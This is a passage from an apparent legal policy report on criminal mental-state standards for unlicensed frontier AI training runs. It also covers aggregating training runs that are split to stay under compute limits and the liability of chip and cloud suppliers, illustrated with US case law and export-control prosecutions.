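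*Ruan v. United States* (2022) may be the closest parallel, because it concerned an activity that is a serious crime unless authorized. Two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, had each been sentenced to more than 20 years in prison for prescribing opioids outside the limits of proper medical practice. The Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorized, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. An honest but unreasonable belief is a defense, although jurors are less likely to accept that an unreasonable belief was honest. If Congress made it a crime to train a large model "except as authorized", an engineer who misread her company's license could rely on *Ruan*.

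Congress can avoid that result by using clear words. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who "knowingly" runs, manages or owns all or part of an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Where the business lacks a required state license, the section applies "whether or not the defendant knew" that it needed one. Congress added those words in 2001. An earlier version required the accused to know that the business was illegal. A federal appeals court upheld the change in *United States v. Talebnejad* (2006). The accused must still know that the business transmits money.

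An AI version would require prosecutors to prove that the accused knew of the training run and its size, but not that they knew of the license rule. It would be simple to prosecute, but experience with section 1960 suggests that officials may be uncomfortable applying it to everyone it covers. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors not to bring these licensing charges in cryptocurrency cases unless the accused knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. The statute itself still doesn't require proof of either, so a later administration could go back to bringing charges without it.

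Prosecutors can prove that someone acted "willfully" without showing that he knew which law he was breaking. Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy guns in Ohio, filed off the serial numbers and sold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. He had no federal license, and dealing without one was a crime only if done willfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that he had to know his conduct was unlawful, but did not have to know about the licensing law in particular. Filing off the serial numbers was strong evidence that he knew he was acting unlawfully. Congress can require more for highly technical crimes. The Court found that it had done so for some tax offenses and, in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), for splitting up cash transactions.

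### Five people and one run

Suppose a law makes it a crime to carry out, assist or fund a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a license. A company plans a run of 9 × 10^25, which doesn't need one. The model is still improving near the end, so the company applies for a license and extends the run to 1.2 × 10^26, passing the limit before the license arrives.

The engineer who set the run's length knows the total and knows that the license hasn't arrived, but she sincerely believes that the law exempts models the company doesn't plan to sell. The chief executive has read the engineer's message with the new total, and when a compliance officer warned her that the license might not have arrived, she told the staff to keep going and didn't check.

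A junior engineer replaces failed chips. He sees the total on a screen every day, but his manager has wrongly told him that the company has its license. An investor who paid for the extension never thought to ask about the size or the license, though a careful investor would have asked about both. An outside contractor wrote software that keeps the chips working together. Her lawyer told her that the company had no license and that helping would be a crime, but she finished the job anyway.

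| Person | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge of the size and the missing license | Willfulness | Section 1960's approach: knowledge of the size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, unless she deliberately avoided the truth | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Engineer who set the length | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, if the jury believes her | Guilty |
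| Junior engineer | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Investor | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Outside contractor | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The contractor, who had no authority over the run, is the only person guilty under every standard. The chief executive could have stopped the run with one message, but she may avoid conviction if the law requires knowledge. The engineer who set the run's length might also avoid conviction if the law required the accused to know that the run was unauthorized, as in *Liparota*.

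Section 1960's approach would make the junior engineer guilty, because he knew the size of the training run and was wrong only about the license. Even a negligence standard would acquit him, since he behaved reasonably. A prosecutor would probably either not charge him or use the threat of charges to get his testimony. It would be better to give him a defense if he reasonably relied on what his employer told him.

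When the accused is a company, a court must also decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. If one employee knows the size of a training run and another knows that there is no license, a court that followed this approach could treat the company as knowing both. English law has traditionally looked for one sufficiently senior person with the guilty mind, which makes large companies harder to convict.

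### Executives who knew nothing

Even if the compliance officer's warning and the engineer's message had never reached the chief executive, she could still have been convicted of an equivalent offense under American food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and shipped some with inaccurate labels. The jury convicted him but not the company, and in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. The statute did not require knowledge, and it covered people with a responsible share in the shipment.

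John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found more on their next visit. Park said he had asked subordinates to deal with it, but he was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defense.

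This responsible-officer doctrine would suit AI companies in some respects. Executives can require a license check before any large run, and personal liability gives them a reason to do so. The doctrine also discourages them from arranging not to hear bad news.

But the doctrine developed around misdemeanors with small fines, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to serious crimes. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran a company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each received three months in prison without proof that he knew the eggs were contaminated. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), and one judge in the majority did so because he thought the men had been negligent. Where an offense requires knowledge, prosecutors must prove it even if the defendant is a senior executive. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil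 Co.* (1991), an appeals court overturned a company president's conviction for knowingly transporting hazardous waste to a site without the right permit, because the jury had been allowed to infer his knowledge from his position and an earlier warning alone.

A responsible-officer offense for AI should therefore carry at most a fine or a short prison sentence. Exposing a chief executive to 20 years in prison for a training run she never heard about would go far beyond *Park*.

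### The federal policy against strict liability

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294* (May 9, 2025) calls strict liability regulatory crimes "generally disfavored", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case. It tells agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead of prosecution for these offenses, and to focus prosecutions on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. New rules that carry criminal penalties should state the mental state required for each element of the offense. Rules that propose strict liability must go through additional White House review.

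An AI regulator would have to take the order seriously, but it would not block a strict-liability AI offense. It covers federal regulations with criminal penalties, so it would apply to an agency rule that sets or changes a compute threshold but not to a limit that Congress wrote into the statute. It also exempts laws on national security and defense, and the government could easily describe an AI limit as a national security measure. The order gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court, and a later president could revoke it.

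Agencies have begun to apply the policy. The order listed four factors for deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors: the harm or risk of harm, the potential gain, the accused's expertise, and evidence that the accused knew of the rule or knew the conduct was unlawful. According to Husch Blackwell's *Trump Administration Clarifies Criminal Enforcement Priorities*, the Treasury and the health department repeated these factors in their own guidance in mid-2025. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that, in guidance to other agencies dated November 21, 2025, it adopted them as its general policy for prosecuting regulatory offenses. In its April 2026 report, the department lists 62 such offenses of its own and explains that the number is low because it mostly enforces crimes that Congress wrote.

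Law firms disagree somewhat about how much will change. Latham & Watkins (2025) thinks the practical effect may be limited, while Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means* predicts that environmental prosecutions may become fewer but more severe, centered on intentional misconduct. For frontier AI, the first three factors would usually favor prosecution, since the developers are experts who stand to make billions from a risky product. The fourth would too, unless the developer could show that it was honestly confused about the rule.

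### Which standard should an AI offense use?

Supporters of strict liability can point out that a frontier developer chooses to enter a dangerous business, employs lawyers and can count operations as they happen. Knowledge in a large company is spread across many people, and executives can keep it that way. If one unlawful run could cause a catastrophe, it may be worth convicting a few careful people to keep everyone else far below the limit.

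Strict liability convicts people who took reasonable care, whom a negligence standard would acquit. Punishing them can make people like them more careful only by driving them out of the field or making them leave a wider margin. A civil fine on the company would give it much the same incentive without imprisoning a junior engineer. Strict liability also relieves the prosecutor of having to prove carelessness, but this may help little when the evidence is mostly logs and messages.

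S. 5493 uses a recklessness standard, which Reason lists among its objections to the bill. The best argument for recklessness is that it covers people like the chief executive in the example, who saw the risk, could have removed it with one question, and chose not to ask. Under a knowledge standard, not asking would protect her unless the prosecutor could prove deliberate avoidance. Recklessness is also a conventional minimum for serious crimes. The American Law Institute's influential 1962 Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness when a statute doesn't specify a mental element.

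Recklessness works well for a compute limit because the risk concerns facts that someone can check, such as the size of the run and whether it has a license. It works much worse for the permanent ban in S. 5493, which depends on what a system can do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that they knew the risk. The trial would then be about whether the risk was justified, so the jury would in effect be deciding national AI policy.

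The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would use a similar standard for a very different purpose. It would protect developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. A court applying that rule could examine harm that had actually occurred, while jurors under S. 5493 might have to judge the risk of a disaster that never happened.

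Willfulness gives the most protection to people who make honest mistakes, which matters while the counting rules are new and disputed. Judges and prosecutors also know the standard from export-control law. After *Bryan*, not knowing which statute the conduct violated is not a defense by itself.

The objection is that this rule rewards people for staying ignorant of the law, or for finding a lawyer who tells them what they want to hear. The engineer who set the run's length avoids conviction because of a mistaken belief about the law that she could have corrected with one phone call. A company could also pay for a legal opinion that its run is exempt and show it to everyone involved. Prosecutors can argue that nobody sincerely relied on the opinion, but that is difficult to prove. The problem would shrink as the law became better known, since few people at frontier companies could plausibly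 claim never to have heard of a compute limit.

### Grading the offense and giving notice

A legislature can set different standards for different penalties. The Clean Water Act allows up to one year in prison for a first negligent violation, three years for a knowing one, and fifteen for someone who knowingly puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An AI statute could make the company pay a civil penalty without proof of fault, treat a reckless violation as a minor crime, and reserve long sentences for people who knew the run was illegal. The chief executive in the example would face the minor charge, and the contractor would face the serious one. The engineer who set the run's length would probably face the minor charge if the law treated ignoring an obvious legal doubt as reckless.

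ControlAI's draft sets the same maximum sentence for the intentional and reckless forms of its main offense, so the judge decides how differently to punish them. One drawback of grading them in the statute instead is that a prosecutor with a weak case can offer the lesser charge to get a guilty plea. But without that grading, the prosecutor can threaten the same defendant with the maximum.

A written notice from the regulator would make knowledge much easier to prove. In it, the regulator could identify the run, give its own count, state that there is no license and order the company to stop by a certain hour. Anyone who read the notice and continued would know the run's size, that it had no license and that the regulator considered it illegal. The inspectors' letter to Park similarly undermined his claim that he could rely on his staff.

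ControlAI's draft has two powers that could work this way. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that the recipient has broken the law or is likely to. An emergency direction requires no violation, but it must give the evidence for the risk, identify the systems or activities it covers, and expire within six months unless renewed. Ignoring either is an offense unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

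Sending a notice to the company doesn't prove that a junior engineer saw it. The regulator should therefore require the company to forward the notice to everyone with control over the run and keep a record of who opened it. The company also needs a short period to save its work and shut the run down, so that staff on duty when the notice arrives aren't criminally liable before they have had time to comply.

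A regulator can't send a warning letter about a run it hasn't discovered, so proof of knowledge must remain enough for a conviction even when no letter was sent. The state can still give some warning in advance. American gun buyers sign a federal form that lists the people who may not have a gun, and prosecutors can later use the signature as evidence of what the buyer knew. Companies that rent out large clusters could require the person responsible for the project to sign a similar page that gives the compute limit, the counting rules and the license requirement. A developer who had signed it would find it hard to claim that he had never heard of the law.

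## How can the law reach a training run split into parts below the limit?

Suppose the law requires a license for any training run above 10^26 operations. An unlicensed developer trains one model in four successive runs of 3 × 10^25 operations each. The model has received 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training in total, but if the statute counts each run separately, the developer has committed no crime.

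The problem arises only when the runs are linked, not when a developer trains four unrelated models with 3 × 10^25 operations each. In the example, the runs are linked because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. The developer could also divide the work between companies that pass the weights along, or between distant data centers that train the model at the same time.

### Training across distant sites

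Splitting a run between locations is the easiest kind of split for the law to handle, if the statute defines a run by the model it produces rather than the building where the training happens. Leading companies already train across locations openly. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models describes training the largest one across several data centers, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same jobs.

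Those sites have fast dedicated connections. Training over the ordinary internet is also possible, but on a much smaller scale. It mostly relies on variants of DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method in which each site trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. Charles and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that the method's results improve predictably as models grow, though they tested it only on models far below frontier size. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using chips on three continents and about 6 × 10^22 operations. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about eight times as many operations, roughly 4.8 × 10^23. That is about a two-hundredth of 10^26, but almost half of 10^24, the level at which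 the draft treaty from MIRI's researchers would ban training altogether.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, which makes it harder to decide who did the training. If hundreds of strangers each supply less than 1 percent of the compute for an illegal run, the organizers who coordinate it are the obvious defendants. A contributor who has no idea of the run's total compute should not be guilty of exceeding the limit.

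### The $10,000 rule

Banking is where the law has dealt most with people who split transactions to stay below a limit. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The duty falls on the bank, so a customer who brought in $9,000 on each of two days had not failed to report anything. Some federal appeals courts held that this was no crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors. Congress made it a crime in 1986, after drug dealers had used it to launder money.

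Two years later Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report the cash payment but could accept a cashier's check. The official lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks, and Ratzlaf bought a check for less than $10,000 at each one.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that Ratzlaf had to know that structuring was illegal, not just know about the banks' duty and try to get around it. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people split up cash for reasons that are not especially wicked. A shop owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the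 risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. She also quoted an 1873 case in which the Court had said that a person could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10.

Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone who splits up cash to avoid a report must know that the law regulates cash, and so can't complain of a lack of notice.

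After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases because agents had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal. People whom juries had already convicted petitioned the courts for relief. Congress removed the willfulness requirement that September. The current offense, in section 5324 of title 31 (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*), requires only that the person acted "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

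A prosecutor must now prove that the defendant split up transactions, knew that banks have to report large ones, and intended to prevent a report, but does not have to prove that the money was unlawful.

### Depositors with lawful money

Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for 38 years. In 2013 the government seized her whole bank account, nearly $33,000, because her deposits were almost always below $10,000. It never charged her with a crime, according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented her, and she got the money back in December 2014. Her innocence is open to some argument, however. The Week's *IRS seizes woman's entire savings* reports her explanation that she thought small deposits saved the bank some paperwork. If that paperwork was the report required for larger deposits, a prosecutor could argue that she meant to evade it.

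Her case was not unusual. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, examined civil seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases, and it was lawful in 252 of them. Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners reached a judge's decision.

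The audit shows how officials behave when a pattern is enough to act on. It doesn't show that juries were convicting innocent people, because these were civil seizures, which need less proof than a conviction. Congress responded in 2019, and under section 5317 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it probably came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* adds that the owner must get notice within 30 days. Congress did not change the offense itself, so a prosecutor could still charge Justice Ginsburg's shop owner.

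A pattern of training runs just below a compute limit would be even weaker evidence. If 10^26 operations require a license, many honest developers will plan runs of 9 × 10^25, since staying below the limit is a legitimate way to comply. The number of people who innocently come close to a fixed limit also tends to grow. The cash threshold has stood at $10,000 since the 1970s while prices have risen several times over, and the *STREAMLINE Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise it to $30,000. Falling chip prices would likewise bring more ordinary developers near a fixed compute limit.

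### Adding connected runs together

Under an aggregation rule, a court counts several things as one. The banking version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, treats cash transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the rule, considered a customer who used two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, and the rule depends on what the company knows.

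Ratzlaf seems to have encountered this rule. At some banks, he and his wife asked for two checks, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and canceled. The rule could not stop him from going to another bank, so Congress also needed the structuring offense.

Aggregation would be more useful in an AI law than in banking law, because the developer is the one who needs the license. The developer's four runs, counted together, amount to training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations without a license.

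Existing AI laws contain parts of such a rule. The EU, California and New York all add the compute from a developer's later training to that of the original run, so the developer in the opening example would be over the 10^26 thresholds in both states.

Both states' laws are weaker on groups of companies. Affiliates count toward the revenue test, but the compute test covers only what "the person" used. Four subsidiaries that each used 3 × 10^25 operations to train the same model could argue that none of them is a frontier developer. A court might well decide that the parent company was the real developer, but a criminal statute shouldn't depend on that. In its 2012 guidance on a similar question, FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are separate customers, unless they don't operate independently. That presumption is reasonable for a family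 that owns a restaurant and a car wash, but too generous for AI companies, which can set up a subsidiary in a day for much less than the price of a training run.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is strongest on hardware. It counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and forbids states to split up or reassign chips so that a cluster escapes monitoring. But nothing in its definitions or its articles on training and chips adds successive runs together. Fine-tuning is a training run of its own, so a developer could argue that each round on an older model gets a new allowance of 10^23 operations. The coalition's inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series, but a national criminal law would need to define when to add the rounds together.

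A clause could read:

> (1) The operations used to train a model include those of every earlier run from which its weights descend, and those of every site that contributed to the same weights.
>
> (2) A person's total includes only operations performed by that person, anyone under common control with that person, or anyone who agreed with that person to train the model.
>
> (3) A person commits the offense of unlicensed training only if the person knew of the runs that make up the total, and either knew that the total exceeded the limit or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it did.

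The clause counts parts together if they build on the same weights, no matter how much time passes between them. A fixed period, like the single business day over which banks add up a customer's cash transactions, would be simpler to apply, but a developer could wait for it to end before starting the next part. The rules for counting operations in a single run would still apply to each part.

American merger law takes a broader approach. Companies must notify the government of large acquisitions, and the Federal Trade Commission's rules apply this duty to the substance of a deal, disregarding any device used to avoid it. This works well enough for a filing requirement with civil penalties, but in a criminal law it would leave a developer unsure whether a prosecutor might later treat several training runs as one.

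### Punishing the purpose

An anti-structuring offense punishes the plan to get around the limit, even if the prosecutor can never prove the total. This matters when logs are missing, or when the parts are connected in a way the aggregation clause doesn't mention. Among the AI proposals, the September 3 summary from Sanders and Casar comes closest. It includes a penalty for attempts to "circumvent" the law but doesn't define circumvention.

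Copying the banking offense word for word would be a mistake. A developer who cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 because she doesn't want to apply for a license has, in a sense, acted for the purpose of evading the license requirement. But she has also done what the law wants, which is to train a smaller model. The offense should cover only someone who means to exceed the limit in pieces:

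> (1) No person shall divide the training of a model among runs, persons or places, or help another person to do so, for the purpose of giving the model more than 10^26 operations of training without a license.
>
> (2) The prosecution need not prove how many operations the model received.
>
> (3) Training a model with fewer operations to stay below the limit is not an offense.

The prosecutor has to prove the total compute the developer intended to use, rather than the total actually used. A budget, a schedule or a message to investors could show that intent. The sizes of the runs could support the case but should not be enough alone, given what happened to depositors under the laws against splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting.

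The separate offense overlaps with the ordinary crime of attempt, since a developer who starts the first of four planned runs may already be attempting unlicensed training. But if the aggregation clause doesn't cover the way the runs are connected, completing the plan would be lawful, so starting it could not be a criminal attempt. The separate offense would still apply in that case. It could also carry a lower maximum sentence than the main offense, because the prosecutor has proved less.

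Whether to require willfulness, as in *Ratzlaf*, is harder to decide. Blackmun's argument seems stronger for AI than it was for cash. Someone who divides $140 million worth of computing into four parts to avoid needing a license obviously knows that a licensing law exists, so the offense need not require proof that the developer also knew about the anti-structuring clause.

Scher and colleagues presume that unauthorized development beyond their limits is aimed at superintelligence, which avoids the problem of proving purpose. The presumption wouldn't help against a training run split into parts that each stay within the limits. An American criminal court also couldn't adopt it, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume intent.

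### Three cases

Suppose four companies with different owners agree to split the training of one model, using 3 × 10^25 operations each. After three of them have finished, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is lawful. The last company passes 10^26 a third of the way through its run and commits the main offense if it knew about the others' work. The other three could be guilty as accomplices or conspirators. If one company's logs have disappeared, the prosecutor can prove only 9 × 10^25 operations, so the main charge fails. The anti-structuring charge still applies to all four companies if their messages describe a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

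Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it every month with another 2 × 10^24. After 15 months the total is exactly 10^26, and the next update exceeds it. The anti-structuring clause doesn't apply because the company never meant to evade the limit, but the aggregation clause does. The company is guilty if it knows the total and continues without a license.

That result is harsh but probably right. The model has had as much training as one that took 10^26 operations in a single run, and the company had more than a year to see the limit coming and apply for a license. Under an absolute cap, no license would be available, so a cap needs the same kind of exemption for small updates as a lowered limit does, perhaps as a yearly allowance.

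If a lab publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, two firms unconnected to each other or to the lab could each download the model and train their own copy with 3 × 10^25 more. Each new model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. Neither firm would be guilty under the aggregation clause, because the lab's operations don't count toward their totals, or under the anti-structuring clause, because neither had the purpose it requires. If the aggregation clause did count the lab's operations, both firms would be guilty of a felony for doing less than a third of the training that the law allows.

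This leniency means that two models above the limit now exist legally. If one firm published its version and the other continued training it, the result could be a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations behind it. The anti-structuring clause would cover this only if someone had planned it, and a prosecutor would have trouble telling such a plan from ordinary open-source development, in which people publish weights so that strangers can build on them. A legislature that finds this gap too dangerous would do better to set a separate, lower limit for further training of published models than to let prosecutors treat every download as an agreement.

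## When should supplying chips or cloud computing to a barred project be a crime?

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a developer without its own chips has to buy or rent thousands of them. The supplier might be a partner in the crime, or might have believed a forged license. US law distinguishes guilty suppliers from innocent ones in three main ways: the crime of material support for terrorism, sanctions and export controls, and the general rule on accomplices.

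### What each crime requires

Section 2339A of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who provides "material support or resources" knowing or intending that they will go toward one of a list of terrorist crimes. Support includes money, equipment, buildings and almost any service. The section applies even if the planned attack never takes place, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it also covers attempts, conspiracies, and disguising the source or ownership of the support.

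Congress passed section 2339A in 1994 and added section 2339B two years later. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* (section 2339B) requires the supplier to know that the government has designated the group as a terrorist organization or that the group engages in terrorism, but not to know about any particular crime. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress added the section because money and many other kinds of support are fungible. For example, a group that gets free food can spend its food budget on explosives.

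An AI offense based on 2339A would cover a cloud company that knows its customer will use the chips for an unlicensed run. One based on 2339B would cover a cloud company that knows its customer is on a list of barred projects, whatever the customer does with the chips.

Sanctions and export controls make the supply itself the crime. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and people during a declared emergency. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sensitive exports. Both laws carry up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. A company that breaks the rules without acting willfully can still owe a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Applied Materials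 received a $252 million civil penalty for shipping chipmaking equipment to China, twice the equipment's $126 million value.

Under the accomplice rule, anyone who aids and abets a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must act to further the crime and intend that it succeed. Someone who actively takes part, knowing in advance what the crime involves, has that intent. But someone must commit the crime, so if the developer gives up after 5 × 10^25 operations, the supplier can be guilty of aiding an attempt at most.

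| Model | What the supplier must know or intend | Does another crime have to happen? | Maximum sentence if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | That the support will go toward a listed crime | No | 15 years for most of the listed crimes |
| Section 2339B | That the recipient is a designated group or engages in terrorism | No | 20 years |
| IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act | That the supply is unlawful | No | 20 years |
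| Aiding and abetting | The main facts of the crime, with intent that it succeed | Yes, or an attempt | Same as for the main crime |

### Harmless work for a barred customer

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organization, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could make this a crime. The statute, Section 2339B, requires that the supporter know of the group's connection to terrorism, but not that they intend to further terrorism. The majority also accepted that even peaceful help can free up a group's resources for violence and give the group legitimacy.

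The argument about resources applies well to compute. If a barred developer owns 10,000 chips and rents another 10,000 for weather forecasting, it can move its own forecasting to the rented chips and use all of its own for the forbidden run. Under an AI version of 2339B, the cloud company would be guilty if it knew the customer was on the list, even if the rented chips ran only weather forecasts.

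A ban on supplying any service to a barred developer would be too broad. The developer may still need payroll software and email, and cutting them off would hurt its staff without doing much to stop a training run. Section 2339B exempts medicine and religious materials, and an AI statute could similarly exempt ordinary office services and small amounts of compute.

The Court added that it was not suggesting Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organizations. Its concern was freedom of speech, so the caveat could protect a professor who answers a barred American lab's questions about training methods, but it shouldn't protect someone who rents chips to the lab. An AI offense should therefore list the physical and computing resources it covers and leave out "expert advice", which the terrorism statute includes.

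### Ordinary service to a dangerous customer

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) gives suppliers more protection. A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and ISIS claimed responsibility. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that they had aided ISIS by letting its supporters use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Knowing that ISIS used their services and failing to remove it did not make the companies liable, because they had treated it like any other user and had no special connection to the attack.

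The lawsuit was civil, but the Court relied heavily on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. A cloud company could cite the decision in its defense if one of its millions of customers turned out to be training an illegal model on a few rented machines. That defense would be harder to make if the customer had 30,000 linked chips and a $140 million bill, because someone at the company would have negotiated the contract and its engineers would probably have helped set up the cluster.

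Two Supreme Court cases show why a supplier's liability for conspiracy can depend on what it sells. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court cleared people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could use, after federal officials had warned it about such sales. The Court distinguished ordinary goods from restricted ones, whose sellers have more reason to suspect illegal use. One AI chip is arguably more like the sugar, since gamers and students use similar hardware, but thirty thousand linked together would be more like the morphine, especially if the law required a license for large training runs.

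### What US law already covers

No federal law forbids supplying chips or cloud computing to an unlicensed American training run, because the run itself isn't a crime. The existing rules on supply are about foreign customers, and IEEPA couldn't easily fill the gap because it deals with foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest.

Commerce's end-use controls can require a license for an otherwise uncontrolled transaction if the supplier knows that it will support uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. They also restrict services that Americans provide. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from conscious disregard of known facts. In guidance from May 13, 2025, Commerce applied these rules to AI training. An American cloud company may need a license if it knows that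 it is helping a company headquartered in China train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also covers selling chips to foreign cloud companies that will do such training.

A Chinese company that rents chips to train a commercial chatbot is mostly outside these rules. Commerce does not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to close what it called a loophole, but the bill was still in Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or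 Remote Possibility?* (2026). Like S. 5493, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) covers chip sales rather than cloud services. It would give Congress a chance to block exports of advanced chips to China and other rivals, much as it can with arms sales. The bill went to the Banking Committee on April 30 and does not appear to have become law. Hawley's S. 321, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would cover both chips and cloud services because its definition of technology includes cloud computing.

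Commerce also proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rest.

### A smuggling case from arrest to sentence

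In August 2025 federal agents arrested two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped to China AI Chips* describes the allegations. The company opened shortly after Commerce began requiring export licenses for advanced chips in October 2022. It sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one payment of $1 million. A December 2024 shipment had a false label, and the defendants' phones held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

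The charge was violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Evidence that a defendant disguised a sale's destination helps to prove willfulness, because people who believe a sale is legal have little reason to hide where it is going.

The same case appears to have ended with a much shorter sentence. Clough (2026) reports in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January to conspiring to export chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". In June, a judge sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for such a conspiracy, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). The extra day probably helps the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer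 than a year.

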